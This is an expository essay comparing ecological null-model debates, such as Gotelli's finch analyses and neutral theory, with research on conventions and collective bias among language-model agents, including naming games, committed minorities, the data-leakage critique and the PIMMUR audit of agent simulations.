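In 2000, Gotelli measured how often different null models make each kind of mistake. A model can ignore the row totals and give every species an equal chance, use them as probabilities so that they hold only on average, or keep them exactly. The same three options apply to the column totals for islands, which gives nine models.

To measure false positives, Gotelli built random tables from the totals of a real data set on West Indian finches and tested each table with all nine models. The tests used a 5 percent cutoff at each end, so a sound model should find a significant pattern in about 10 percent of random tables. The averages over four statistics were:

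| Treatment of species' totals | Islands equally likely | Islands in proportion | Islands' totals exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species equally likely | 49% | 43% | 70% |
| Species in proportion | 43% | 40% | 57% |
| Species' totals exact | 6% | 14% | 6% |

Only the models in the bottom row, which keep each species' exact number of islands, come near 10 percent. But this doesn't fully answer the Narcissus objection. Three of Gotelli's four methods for generating the random tables also kept each species' observed number of islands, so models that ignored those numbers were likely to do badly. The comparison shows what goes wrong if species differ in how widespread they are for reasons other than competition, but it can't establish that they do. Gotelli grants that the critics may be right about where the totals come from.

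Gotelli then checked whether the tests missed real effects, starting from a table of 20 species and 20 sites in which 100 of the 190 pairs never met. The program scrambled this table a little at a time, and Gotelli noted when each test stopped finding the pattern. Counts of checkerboard pairs did poorly, because a single shared site disqualifies a pair. The C-score changes less. If two species occupy five islands each and share none, their score is 25, and it drops only to 16 when one species swaps one of its islands for one of the other's. Combined with exact row and column totals, the C-score stayed significant until about half the cells had moved. Exact totals therefore don't always hide competition. They hide it completely in the example with two finches because they allow no other pattern, but a larger table can be rearranged in many ways that break up the pattern.

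The verdict on the real finches depends heavily on these choices. Of the 136 possible pairs among 17 species on 19 islands, 91 never share an island. Chance could explain much of this apparent evidence of competition, because the average species lives on only about three islands. Two species placed at random on three islands each would share no island 58 percent of the time.

- If the model scatters the records over the whole table without keeping any totals, it produces about 71 checkerboard pairs. The real 91 then look like a clear effect of competition.
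- If it keeps both sets of totals, it produces about 89, and 91 is nothing unusual.
- The real C-score is 3.79. Free scattering gives an average of 7.21, which makes the finches look more mixed than chance.
- With both sets of totals kept, the average C-score is 2.75, and the finches look more separate than chance, with a probability below 1 in 1,000.

Gotelli trusts the last of these results most, because that combination had few false positives and worked well on noisy data. By that result, the finches share islands less than they would by chance, but the number of perfect checkerboards is no higher than expected by chance.

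In a second data set, the result depended on how the null model treated empty sites. Of 25 small ant traps in a Virginia field, 13 caught no ants. A model that places ants in proportion to each trap's catch puts all the simulated ants in the other 12, so the real ants look unusually separate by comparison. The effect disappears if the model makes every trap equally likely to catch an ant. Gotelli prefers the second model here because the traps were identical and close together in a uniform field, whereas islands differ in size, so a model should preserve each island's total.

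Ulrich and Gotelli (2013), in *Pattern detection in null model analysis*, later cast doubt on earlier findings of separation that relied on Gotelli's preferred combination, the C-score with both totals fixed. They suggest using several measures together and breaking the overall result down into individual pairs of species or sites.

Ecologists also still disagree about the birds that started the argument. Collins and colleagues note that the Bismarck data they needed became public only in 2001. *Pairwise co-existence of Bismarck and Solomon landbird species* reports that unusually exclusive pairs are proportionately more common among pairs from the same genus than among other pairs, as competition would predict. Connor, Collins and Simberloff (2013), however, conclude that the same biological and environmental processes shape the distributions of related and unrelated pairs. Both analyses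 compare similar species with dissimilar ones, which addresses the dilution problem. This comparison also makes the result less dependent on the null model, because an error that affects all pairs equally can't create a difference between the two groups.

### Neutral theory and neutral copying

Instead of shuffling a table to remove a mechanism, a researcher can write down a complete process that doesn't contain it, as Stephen Hubbell did in his 2001 neutral theory. In Hubbell's model, the number of trees in a forest never changes. When a tree dies, the offspring of a randomly chosen local tree usually replaces it, and occasionally an immigrant from the wider region does. New species appear in that region now and then. Trees compete for space, but every tree has the same chance of dying or reproducing, whatever its species.

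Chance alone makes some species in this forest common and others rare. Vellend (2014) notes that several of the theory's predictions agree well with field data even though it ignores the differences between species. The theory's best-known success is predicting the species-abundance distribution, which describes how many species are common, middling or rare.

Alexander Bentley, Matthew Hahn and Stephen Shennan applied the same idea to culture in 2004. In their model, each person copies the choice of a randomly selected person from the previous time step, except for a small fraction who invent something new. Suppose 1,000 babies are born each year and 1 percent of parents make up a name. Two babies have the same name if neither name is new, and if their parents either copied the same baby or copied two babies who already shared a name. Let F be the chance that two random babies share a name.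 Once the system settles down, F satisfies

F = 0.99² × (1/1,000 + 999/1,000 × F)

and so F is about 4.7 percent. Names coincide as often as they would if there were only 21 names, all equally popular, although parents invent ten new ones every year and nobody prefers any name to another. Bentley and colleagues found that this model could explain the distributions of first names, decorations on ancient pottery and citations of patents, in which a few variants are very common and most are rare. They concluded that cultural choices are often value-neutral.

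### Why a good fit proves so little

In 2003, Brian McGill tested Hubbell's theory against a much simpler alternative, the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the species' abundances form a bell curve. Across several data sets, the neutral model usually fitted no better. Igor Volkov and colleagues replied the same year with an exact solution of the neutral model that fitted the trees of Barro Colorado Island in Panama better than the log-normal did. Results this close mostly show that the abundance curve is weak evidence. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale appears whenever many independent factors multiply, and those factors could include every advantage that neutral theory leaves out.

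Gotelli and McGill point out that researchers usually have to guess the neutral model's free parameters or estimate them from the data, which may bias the tests toward a good fit. They recommend testing the model's assumptions directly.

One could do this for the naming model by tracking changes over time. Under neutral copying, a name given to 10 percent of 1,000 babies this year should go to 9.9 percent next year, give or take about one percentage point. If it jumps to 15 percent, the copying wasn't neutral, even if the distribution of popular and rare names matches the model's prediction.

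Failing to reject a model is also weak support when the test could hardly have rejected it. A coin that lands on heads 55 percent of the time will pass as fair in about 94 percent of standard tests with 20 tosses. Bausman and Halina (2018), in *Not Null Enough*, argue that the surrounding experiment and mathematics justify giving a statistical null hypothesis the benefit of the doubt, but that being simple doesn't justify giving it to a scientific theory. They find that researchers in ecology and in comparative psychology, the study of animal minds, give it to theories anyway.

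Even a truly neutral process may involve careful thought. Suppose all parents name their baby after the child of the friend they most admire, and admiration has nothing to do with names. Each parent chooses deliberately, but names spread across the population as they do under random copying. The model is neutral in the sense that no name has an advantage over another.

Vellend describes a consensus that both chance and differences between species matter, which leaves ecologists to argue about how much each contributes.

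### What a null model may keep

Gotelli stressed in a 2001 essay that a null model doesn't have to be random in every way. It can include as much real structure as the researcher likes, provided it is random with respect to the mechanism being tested. The structure it holds fixed must therefore not be a product of that mechanism. The calculation alone can't show whether this is so, because the data table records which islands a finch lives on but not why it lives there.

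One remedy is to take the null model's fixed quantities from a place the mechanism could not have affected. In the example where finch A excludes finch B from nine islands out of ten, suppose a neighboring archipelago has no A, and B lives on 80 percent of its islands. If B had the same 80 percent chance of living on each island here, regardless of A, the probability that it would be missing from all nine of A's islands would be 0.2⁹, or about 1 in 2 million. Under the null model that took B's total from the disputed islands, the probability was 1 in 10. The neighboring islands may suit B better for other reasons, but a researcher can investigate that by comparing the size, climate and vegetation of the islands in both archipelagos.

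When no outside source exists, Gotelli recommends running several null models that differ in one constraint at a time. If the verdict changes when the model no longer holds the number of species per island fixed, researchers should debate what determines that number. Gotelli admits that this approach may tempt researchers to search for the model that supports their view, so it works best when they report all the results.

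The choice of statistic matters too. One of Gotelli's four statistics, the variance ratio, measures how much the number of species varies from island to island. A null model that keeps each island's total gives the same variance ratio in every random table, so the comparison can never find a difference. The same would happen with a group of language models that has settled on one letter if a researcher shuffled which agent made which choice within each round, because the group would be just as unanimous in every shuffled version.

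## The view that interaction creates new behavior: conventions among language models

Researchers who work with language models can compare the same agent alone and in a group, whereas ecologists had to infer the effects of competition from where species ended up. Some of these researchers conclude that interaction creates new behavior. In their experiments, groups of agents agree on a convention without being told to, and some groups strongly favor one option even though the same agents show no preference when tested alone.

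Proponents of this view often quote "more is different", the title of physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 article on why large collections of simple parts follow laws of their own. In the City St George's press release *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, Ariel Flint Ashery says that what the agents do together "can't be reduced to what they do alone." Lee and colleagues go further and call the resulting group biases "untraceable to individual agents."

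### The naming game, step by step

The word-list agents from the first section come from the minimal naming game, which Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues introduced in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2006). Every agent starts with an empty list, and a speaker whose list is empty invents a word. If the word is new to the hearer, the hearer adds it to its list. Under the pruning rule, if the hearer already has the word, both agents delete all their other words.

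With four agents, a game might go like this:

| Step | Ana's list | Ben's list | Cleo's list | Dan's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana invents "pim" and says it to Ben | pim | pim | | |
| 2. Cleo invents "tok" and says it to Dan | pim | pim | tok | tok |
| 3. Ben says "pim" to Cleo | pim | pim | tok, pim | tok |
| 4. Dan says "tok" to Ana | pim, tok | pim | tok, pim | tok |
| 5. Cleo says "pim" to Ana, who knows it | pim | pim | pim | tok |
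| 6. Ana says "pim" to Dan | pim | pim | pim | tok, pim |
| 7. Ben says "pim" to Dan, who now knows it | pim | pim | pim | pim |

After step 4 the two words are in the same position, so luck decides which one wins. Cleo then happens to say "pim". If Cleo had said "tok" instead, three of the four agents would have had only "tok".

Given enough time, the agents are certain to settle on one word, because a run of conversations that produces agreement is always possible, however unlikely. From any starting point, one agent could speak twice to each of the others and use the same word every time, which would leave everyone with only that word. In a group of four, this takes six conversations. Baronchelli and colleagues also found that the number of conversations needed grows roughly as the population size to the power 1.5. A population four times as large needs eight times as many conversations,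 or twice as many per agent.

They designed the agents to use as little processing power as possible and described the model as a "lower-bound on cognitive complexity". It was therefore a baseline for conventions long before anyone tried the game on language models.

### Language models in the same game

Ashery and colleagues (*Science Advances*, May 2025) replaced the word-list agents with four language models that are now old: Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both agents choose at the same time, instead of acting as speaker and hearer. The prompt describes a 100-round game between "Player 1" and "Player 2", and the agent answers with the letter Player 1 should pick. The prompt lists the letters in a new random order each time, so that an agent can't favor whichever comes first.

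Ashery and colleagues prompt the model to think step by step but to give its letter before its reason. They chose this order so that the wording of an explanation couldn't influence the choice. The order also means that any reasoning the model writes comes too late to help it coordinate.

Llama 2, the least advanced of the four models, took the longest to agree. Llama 3 agents also reached agreement in groups of 200, and when they could choose from all 26 letters. The larger groups needed about as many rounds as the smaller ones.

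### Groups that favor a letter their members don't

Some letters won far more often than others among the language models, whereas every word in the word-list model has the same chance of winning. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. To find its source, they limited the choice to Q and M, asked agents with empty memories to pick a letter 5,000 or 10,000 times, and then ran 40 groups of each model. The table also includes results from a later experiment in which they planted agents that always chose the other letter.

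| Model | Single agents choosing M | Groups settling on M, out of 40 | Planted agents needed to overturn Q | Planted agents needed to overturn M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 | 2% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 | 0% | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 21% | 21% |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 | 46% | 67% |

None of the single-agent figures differs significantly from 50 percent. The group results for the three Llama models are far more uneven than chance would produce, but Claude's 26-to-14 split is not, since 40 tosses of a fair coin come out at least that uneven about 8 percent of the time. The bias also depends on the options. Ashery and colleagues report that Llama 3 groups chose X over Y and "Alice" over "Bob" in all 40 runs, but F over J in only 24, which could easily be chance.

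In Llama 3.1, the bias develops over the first few rounds. After one round, an agent still picks M only 48.7 percent of the time, averaged over the histories it might have. After two rounds the figure is 56.3 percent, so a forecast based on the first two choices would have missed the bias. From then on, agents match on M more often, which makes them choose it even more.

Developers fine-tune most models to follow instructions, and this might have caused the asymmetry. To check, Ashery and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 without that training. It initially favored neither of the two random strings it could choose from, but after one round it chose one of them 63 percent of the time.

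### Committed minorities

A committed minority is a set of agents that always make the same choice, whatever the others do. Ashery and colleagues began with groups in which every agent remembered only matches on one letter, then added committed agents that always chose the other letter. When there were fewer committed agents than a threshold they call the critical mass, the rest of the group mostly kept its convention. When the number of committed agents reached the critical mass, everyone switched.

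One committed agent among 48 was enough to switch a Llama 3 group from Q to M, but switching it from M to Q took six. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. Llama 2 groups kept M until 16 of the 24 agents, two thirds of the group, were committed to Q. For most of the models, a switch counted only if it happened within 30 rounds, so fewer committed agents might have succeeded given more time.

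Ashery and colleagues compare these numbers with theoretical models, which put the critical mass between 10 and 40 percent, and with an experiment on people, which found about 25 percent. The range among language models is much wider. The critical mass also follows the collective bias, since no language model needed a larger minority to abandon Q than to abandon M.

### What changes with group size

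*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) examines how these effects depend on the number of agents. The experiments used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B, with eleven pairs of words that carry social meaning, such as "man" and "woman". The words refer to nothing in the game, so a group that settles on one isn't expressing an opinion.

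Flint and colleagues made a table of the probability with which a model chooses each word after every possible history, because running thousands of language models through thousands of rounds would cost too much. An agent remembers up to five rounds, and each round has four possible results, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 histories. The simulated agents then used this table to choose their next move.

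In groups of 24, they found three relations between what one agent prefers at the start and what the group does:

- Amplification: agents lean toward a word, and groups settle on it more often still. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 groups did this with "Mexican" over "American".
- Induction: agents have no initial preference, but groups do. Both models' groups favored "African" over "White".
- Reversal: groups settle on the word that agents initially like less. Single agents of both models leaned toward "straight" over "gay", and the groups went the other way. With Llama 3.1 this happened only in groups of six or more.

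The direction also depends on the model. When the choice was between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preferences.

Larger groups are more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", 59.9 percent of groups settled on "African" with 3 agents, 72.0 percent with 10, 98.1 percent with 100, and practically 100 percent with 1,000. The group size needed to make the result certain varied widely. Two agents were enough for Llama with "short" and "tall", but Qwen needed about 10,000 for "Black" and "White".

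Flint and colleagues explain this with a calculation for an infinitely large group, in which luck averages out. They follow the share of agents that hold each possible memory:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents leaving memory k, and the second counts agents arriving at it.

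The equation shows whether a convention can last. If a few agents deviate from complete agreement and the deviations die out, the convention is stable. For most combinations of model and word pair, either only the favored word is stable, or both words are stable and the group usually starts closer to the favored one. With "less" and "more", neither word is stable for Llama, and large Llama groups indeed never agreed.

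### Predicting the group from its members

The table of response rates shows how single agents respond to invented histories. If these rates predict how real groups behave, the group bias can be traced to individual agents after all.

In the preprint of their paper, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), Flint and colleagues compared the recorded probabilities with 1,000 ordinary text answers for each of 64 three-round histories. The probabilities and the answers differed significantly at the 5 percent level for four histories, when about three would be expected by chance. They then ran real groups of language models at several sizes, for three combinations of model and word pair, and the results closely matched the simulations.

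This isn't surprising, because the agents learn nothing about one another except what is in their memories. In this game, each language model is equivalent to a table with 1,365 rows. Whether its behavior in a group reduces to its behavior alone depends on what "alone" means. An agent's first answer doesn't reveal the bias, but its full table is enough to calculate it.

Much of the view still holds, because interaction determines which histories occur, and the effects of those histories combine in ways that are hard to predict from the table. A developer who tested only first answers would have concluded that Llama 3.1 was neutral between Q and M, yet every group chose M. Ashery and colleagues' practical conclusion that developers should test groups as well as single models therefore stands, even though the group doesn't change how each model responds to a given history.

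Richer conversation could make the stronger claim harder to dismiss. When Flint and colleagues let agents attach short justifications to their choices, groups of initially neutral agents still developed a bias that grew with group size. Nobody could list every possible history of such conversations, so a complete table can't be built. Flint and colleagues have not yet established whether reversals also occur when agents give justifications.

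### Does pruning make agreement trivial?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suspect that the models recognize the game from their training data. They also object to the pruning rule. Two agents that have just matched keep only the matching word, which necessarily makes them more likely to match on it again. They point to the line of code that implements this rule and call the model's later choice of that word "trivial."

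In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Ashery and colleagues answer that agreement within pairs can prevent agreement in the group. Suppose 24 agents play in twelve pairs with two letters, and every agent that matches keeps its letter forever. About six pairs match in the first round, and the chance that all six match on the same letter is 1 in 32. Otherwise, the group is permanently split. Ashery and colleagues add that pruning treats all words alike, so it can't explain why groups favor M.

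Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues had already measured how much pruning matters for word-list agents in *Non-equilibrium phase transition in negotiation dynamics*. Their agents prune after a match only with probability β. If they never prune, every agent ends up knowing every word. The group agrees on one word if β is above 1/3, and at least two words survive indefinitely if it is below 1/3.

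To derive the threshold, suppose nearly everyone knows only "pim", and a few undecided agents also know "tok". When an undecided agent meets a pim-only agent, either is equally likely to speak, so the word is "pim" three times in four. The undecided agent then drops "tok" with probability β. One time in four the word is "tok", and the other agent becomes undecided too. Undecided agents die out only if ¾β is greater than ¼, so β must be above 1/3. The two agents don't both have to drop words. *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) reports that if only the hearer does, increasing the group size slows agreement no more than in the standard game.

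So Barrie and Törnberg are right that pruning drives agreement among word-list agents, but the language models don't appear to prune. The line they cite is in NG_module.py, which generates data for the theoretical model, according to the README of *AI-norms*, the experiment's code repository. The reply makes this less clear by defending the rule as an integral part of the design. Yet the paper describes the agents' memory as a record of recent rounds, including failures, and its table of Llama 3.1's responses includes agents that remember both a mismatch and a later match. Flint and colleagues state that each new round replaces the oldest one in memory, whether or not the agents matched, and their groups nearly always agreed.

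The objection is stronger without the pruning rule. Language models tend to repeat a letter that has just matched, which has much the same effect as pruning has for word-list agents. This habit is a property of each individual agent, and it doesn't stop the group from changing, because an agent can still switch letters after a mismatch. Ashery and colleagues are right that agreement in pairs doesn't automatically lead to agreement across the group. But agents with no understanding of the game also reach group agreement, so reaching it is no evidence of understanding.

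### Bias without thought

A made-up rule, which comes from none of these papers, shows how much a group can do without thought or pruning. Each agent remembers the last three choices it saw and copies the majority. If a share x of all choices are M, the chance of seeing at least two Ms in three is

x³ + 3x²(1 − x) = x²(3 − 2x)

If 55 percent of choices are M at first, the share rises to 57.5 percent in the next round, then to 61.1 and 66.4 percent, and reaches 99.9 percent after eight rounds. A slight preference becomes a convention even though no agent has the goal of forming one.

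Larger groups of these agents are also more predictable. If each agent has a 55 percent chance of starting with M, M has the initial majority in 57 percent of groups of 3, 84 percent of groups of 101 and 99.9 percent of groups of 1,001. The early majority usually wins, so larger groups settle on M more reliably. GPT-4o's figures for "African" rise in much the same way, so the rise alone doesn't require anything special about language models.

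Committed minorities can overturn the convention too. If a share c of agents always choose Q and the rest copy the majority, the share of Q in the next round is c + (1 − c)x²(3 − 2x), where x is now the current share of Q. Starting from a group that uses only M, 10 percent committed agents raise the share of Q to one sixth, where it stays. With 12 percent, Q takes over completely. The critical mass is one ninth, or about 11 percent, close to the 13 percent needed to overturn M in Llama 3 groups.

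However, majority copying can't explain induction or reversal. When agents begin evenly divided, each letter wins half the time, and in a large group the letter that starts behind almost always loses. The minimal naming game has the same limit. When Flint and colleagues gave its agents a fixed preference for one word, the groups only amplified that preference.

A second made-up rule avoids this limit by separating an agent's first choice from its response to mixed evidence. Each agent starts with M only 40 percent of the time. It then remembers the last two choices it saw and copies them if they agree. If they disagree, it picks M 60 percent of the time. The share of M in the next round is x² + 1.2x(1 − x), so it rises from 40 percent to 44.8, 49.7, 54.7 and 59.7 percent, and eventually to 100. The group reverses its members' initial preference. If the agents had started at 50 percent, the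 same rule would have produced a group bias even though no agent had an initial preference. The rule also makes Q unstable, as it was for Llama 3.1. If 1 percent of choices in a Q group are M by mistake, 1.2 percent will be M in the next round, and M will keep spreading.

Collective bias would therefore have to take a different form to show that a group adds something of its own. The most direct evidence would be a group result that the measured responses of single agents do not predict. The responses might also show that agents reason about the group, for example by working out that their partners keep changing. According to Ashery and colleagues' reply, some people in an earlier naming experiment did work this out. When Ashery and colleagues described the game to language models and asked who the opponent was, every model answered every time that it was a single player.

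## The view that agents repeat what they have read

The response tables from the naming game record what a language-model agent does after every possible history, but not where it learned to do it. Scientists have published work on naming games since the 1990s, and a large model's training data probably include some of it, so the agent may have learned its responses from earlier experiments. This concern doesn't apply to random agents, because they aren't trained on any text.

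Data leakage occurs when a model's training data includes the experiment, or the results, on which researchers test it. Barrie and Törnberg consider it manageable in ordinary data analysis. For example, someone who uses a model to sort news articles can check it on articles published after its training ended. But researchers who test whether agents form conventions are looking for a result that is already in the literature, and new runs of the simulation don't change that.

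### Same choices, different causes

Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they predict the same observations, so no number of those observations can favor either one. Suppose one agent, the reasoner, works out from the payoffs that it should keep its letter after a match, while another, the reciter, remembers reading that players in such games do so. If they respond identically to all 1,365 possible histories, groups of reasoners will behave the same way as groups of reciters, regardless of group size or the number of runs.

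A random baseline can't show whether agents are reasoning or repeating what they have read, because both kinds of agent beat chance by the same amount. A rule-based learner can't show this either. If it reproduces the result, then a short rule is enough to produce it, but the language model could have remembered that rule or worked it out.

However, a reasoner and a reciter that are observationally equivalent in one experiment may act differently in another game, and running that game can tell them apart. The distinction between them is also not entirely sharp, because a language model learned from text how to work out a payoff. A test can still establish whether an agent's choices follow the payoffs when these differ from the ones in the literature.

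### Asking the models

Barrie and Törnberg tested this more directly by showing 14 models the description of the game that Ashery and colleagues had used. They asked each one whether the setup resembled any existing model or theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. They asked each question ten times. GPT-4.1 scored the answers, and Barrie and Törnberg checked its scores by hand.

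Most models, including some from the original experiment, recognized a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. They did less well on the third question, though many still predicted that play would converge on one option. In the example Barrie and Törnberg print, GPT-4.1 answered all three questions correctly but did not specifically identify the game as the naming game.

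The three answers differ in how strongly they suggest leakage. The first question invites the model to name a theory, and the test had no invented setup to show how often models would name one even for a setup they couldn't have read about. A player who knew no game theory could work out the second answer from the payoffs. If the partner repeats its last letter with probability q, repeating earns 100q − 50(1 − q) points on average, and switching earns at most 100(1 − q) − 50q, so repeating is better whenever q is above one half. The third answer matters most because it concerns the group's result, which the models would have to know in order to reproduce it, and they did worst on this question.

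Researchers can also search the reasons that agents give while they play. *Machine Spirits* (2026) did this for simulated asset markets. OpenAI's o3 model mentioned "previous experiments" and "Hommes", the surname of an economist who runs experiments of this type, although most such terms turned up only once or twice in 1,800 explanations. Such a mention is good evidence that the model recognized the experiment, but finding none is weak evidence that it didn't, since an agent needn't mention everything that influences its choice.

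Even a model that recognizes an experiment may not act out the result. In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) built 30 simulated experiments from classic studies of people. They asked models to predict the direction of each effect, then had agents play through the experiment. The best model had a net score of 0.847 for predictions but only 0.453 for simulations. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the gap with an invented case in which people and agents hold the same beliefs about when cooperation benefits them. The people cooperate only when they expect to benefit, while the agents always cooperate, so a change that raises cooperation among people has no effect on the agents.

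In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) asked twelve fairly small models whether they recognized five classic games. The models' answers did not predict any measure of how they played. So Barrie and Törnberg's test shows only that models could be reciting what they have read. It also can't rule out recitation, because a model that reproduces only half of the known effects may still be reciting that half.

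### What the reply answers

In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Ashery and colleagues first note that the models believed they faced a single opponent. Models that drew on papers about the naming game should have expected many partners, since most of those papers describe large populations. When Barrie and Törnberg questioned GPT-4.1, it also predicted that rational players would "lock in" to their first successful choice. Agents that did so would leave the group split between rival letters.

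This is a good answer to the suggestion that agents know how their local choices produce a group-wide convention and act on that knowledge, but it doesn't rule out a more limited kind of recall. Textbooks also cover repeated two-player games, and an agent could reproduce a two-player strategy without any information about the larger group. The word-list agents show that habits that work for a pair can be enough to bring a whole group to agreement.

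Ashery and colleagues also stress that the alternatives are symmetric. Neither Q nor M is the correct answer, so the agents could not have learned from a publication which one to settle on. They could still have read that players settle on something, just as a traveler may have read that every country drives on one side of the road and still have to find out which side.

Ashery and colleagues chose a symmetric game partly because they distrust other games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People often reject low offers, even though accepting would leave them better off. This is among the best-known findings in behavioral economics. When Ashery and colleagues informally questioned models about the game in early 2024, most of the models' responses cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices.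 On this evidence, the objection is sound for some games, even if it fails for the one they chose.

Agents following a script can still give way to a committed minority. Ashery and colleagues argue that such agents would ignore the minority and keep the established letter, whereas the actual groups switched. But an agent that recites "choose what your recent partners chose" will also switch if the minority persists, so the reversals show only that behavior depends on context. Researchers had also published the same kind of reversal among people in 2018.

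The size of the minority needed to cause a switch is more informative. If the language models were reproducing the human result, they should have switched when the minority reached about 25 percent, but their thresholds ranged from zero to 67 percent.

The zero is for Llama 3.1, whose groups abandoned Q without any committed agents, and this is the best point in the reply. A player who remembers that conventions last, or that one should repeat what works, has no reason to abandon a letter everyone agrees on. The literature also doesn't predict a collective bias toward M, let alone one whose strength varies by model. Recall of earlier experiments is therefore a poor explanation for these results.

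Barrie and Törnberg's claim that agents reproduce known findings does not explain the bias, although it could explain the agreement itself. The bias may still come from the training data in some other way, such as how the model learned the two letters.

### The PIMMUR audit

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audited 576 simulations from 350 papers that appeared between December 2022 and May 2026. PIMMUR stands for six conditions that a simulation should meet before its results count as evidence about people. Its percentages exclude simulations whose papers gave too little detail to judge.

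| Principle | What it requires | Simulations that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values, personality or role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do, not to figures the researcher supplies | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't push agents toward the expected behavior | 46.7% |
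| Unawareness | Models can't tell from the prompt what the experiment tests | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the outcome with data on people, not only with a theory | 36.1% |

Of the 576 simulations, 91.1 percent broke at least one principle. To measure unawareness, the researchers gave the original prompts to six recent models and asked each to infer what the simulation was for. The models were right 65.2 percent of the time. The figure was about 95 percent for bargaining games such as the ultimatum game and about 63 percent for coordination games, which fits Ashery and colleagues' view that bargaining games are more contaminated.

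An earlier pilot with older models found a recognition rate of 50.8 percent, and *The PIMMUR Principles* concludes that the problem grows as models improve. This is plausible, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so some of the increase may come from the choice of experiments.

The researchers also reran five published simulations after correcting the faults they had found. Four of the five effects shrank, for different reasons.

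In a simulation of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits existing beliefs. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56 to 33 percent, according to an earlier version of the audit. In a game of telephone, the original prompt told agents to pass a message down a chain as accurately as possible. Without that instruction, the message lost its meaning faster, and steady distortion replaced the high fidelity of the original chain. This was the closest any of the five came to a reversal. Both results show agents obeying the prompt and have little to do with what the agents had read.

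A third simulation studied the herd effect by telling a lone agent how many others had chosen each answer. When agents instead had to learn one another's opinions through discussion, they changed their answers less often, and in some configurations the effect disappeared.

The best evidence of recall comes from the fourth, on social balance. The psychologist Fritz Heider proposed in 1946 that groups of three tend toward certain patterns of friendship, such as two friends with a common enemy. The original prompts described who liked whom and asked agents to update their opinions. Agents often cited Heider's theory when they explained their decisions, and 60.7 percent of groups were balanced. The share fell to 34.4 percent when agents had to infer relationships from conversation, without any hint of the theory.

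The missing hint may not explain all of this drop. When the researchers added their changes step by step, interaction alone made almost no difference, and varied profiles lowered the share by 14 percentage points. The full redesign lowered it by 26 points. Hiding the relationships also makes balance harder for anyone to achieve, whether or not they know Heider's theory.

It is also unclear whether the original 60.7 percent was far above chance or no better than chance, because the chance rate depends on how one counts. Three agents form three pairs, and if a coin toss decides whether each pair are friends or enemies, there are eight equally likely patterns. Five of these are balanced by the study's definition, so coin tosses would produce 62.5 percent. If each agent instead tosses a coin for its opinion of each other agent, and a pair counts only when both opinions agree, the figure is 5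 in 64, or about 8 percent.

The fifth effect also appeared with the redesigned prompt. In a simulated social network, newcomers saw how many friends everyone had and chose whom to befriend, and a few agents became far more popular than the rest. Popularity showed the same broad spread when the prompt left out the friend counts and newcomers had only conversations to go on, so that result can't be a response to the counts.

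The abstract describes collective phenomena that "often vanish or reverse", but most of these five shrank. Most of the corrections changed the instructions or the flow of information, so the reruns provide more evidence about experimenters steering their agents than about agents repeating what they have read.

### Experiments that can tell the difference

An experiment can separate recall from reasoning only if the two would lead an agent to different choices. One way to arrange this is to use a game that nobody has written about. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, using a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model that was perfect on textbook games. They gave it tables of random payoffs, without names or stories, for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The model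 had to state how often each player should choose each action. It succeeded if, in at least one of four attempts, neither player could gain much by deviating from the stated frequencies.

| Method | 2 actions each | 3 actions each | 5 actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| Every action equally often | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| The single action with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% |

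On random games, a one-line rule easily beat the model, and choosing all actions with equal probability also beat it when there were five actions. Calculation therefore explains little of the model's perfect record on famous games. But the random games are also harder. When each player has two actions, about two thirds of random games have a solution in which both players always choose the same action. With five actions, only about 4 percent do, and in the rest players must calculate the exact probability of playing each action. A cleaner test would vary how familiar the games are while keeping their difficulty constant. The model is also far smaller than the leading ones, which may do much better.

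Barrie and Törnberg see a practical obstacle to using new games: a researcher who wants to compare agents with people needs data on how people play, and the literature has none for a new game. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, collected the data themselves. They generated 883,320 variations on a game in which players request a sum of money and earn a bonus for requesting exactly one less than their opponent. They then drew 1,500 of these games at random and had 4,500 people play one each.

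Manning and Horton's agents used GPT-4o with instructions, tuned on the original game, about how many steps ahead to think. These agents gave 1.54 times as much probability to people's choices as the same model did without the instructions, and 1.38 times as much as equilibrium theory did. Nobody had played most of these games before, so the agents could hardly have remembered the results, but they could still have drawn on what they had read about the original game. Manning and Horton tested only single decisions, so their success doesn't extend to societies that interact for many rounds.

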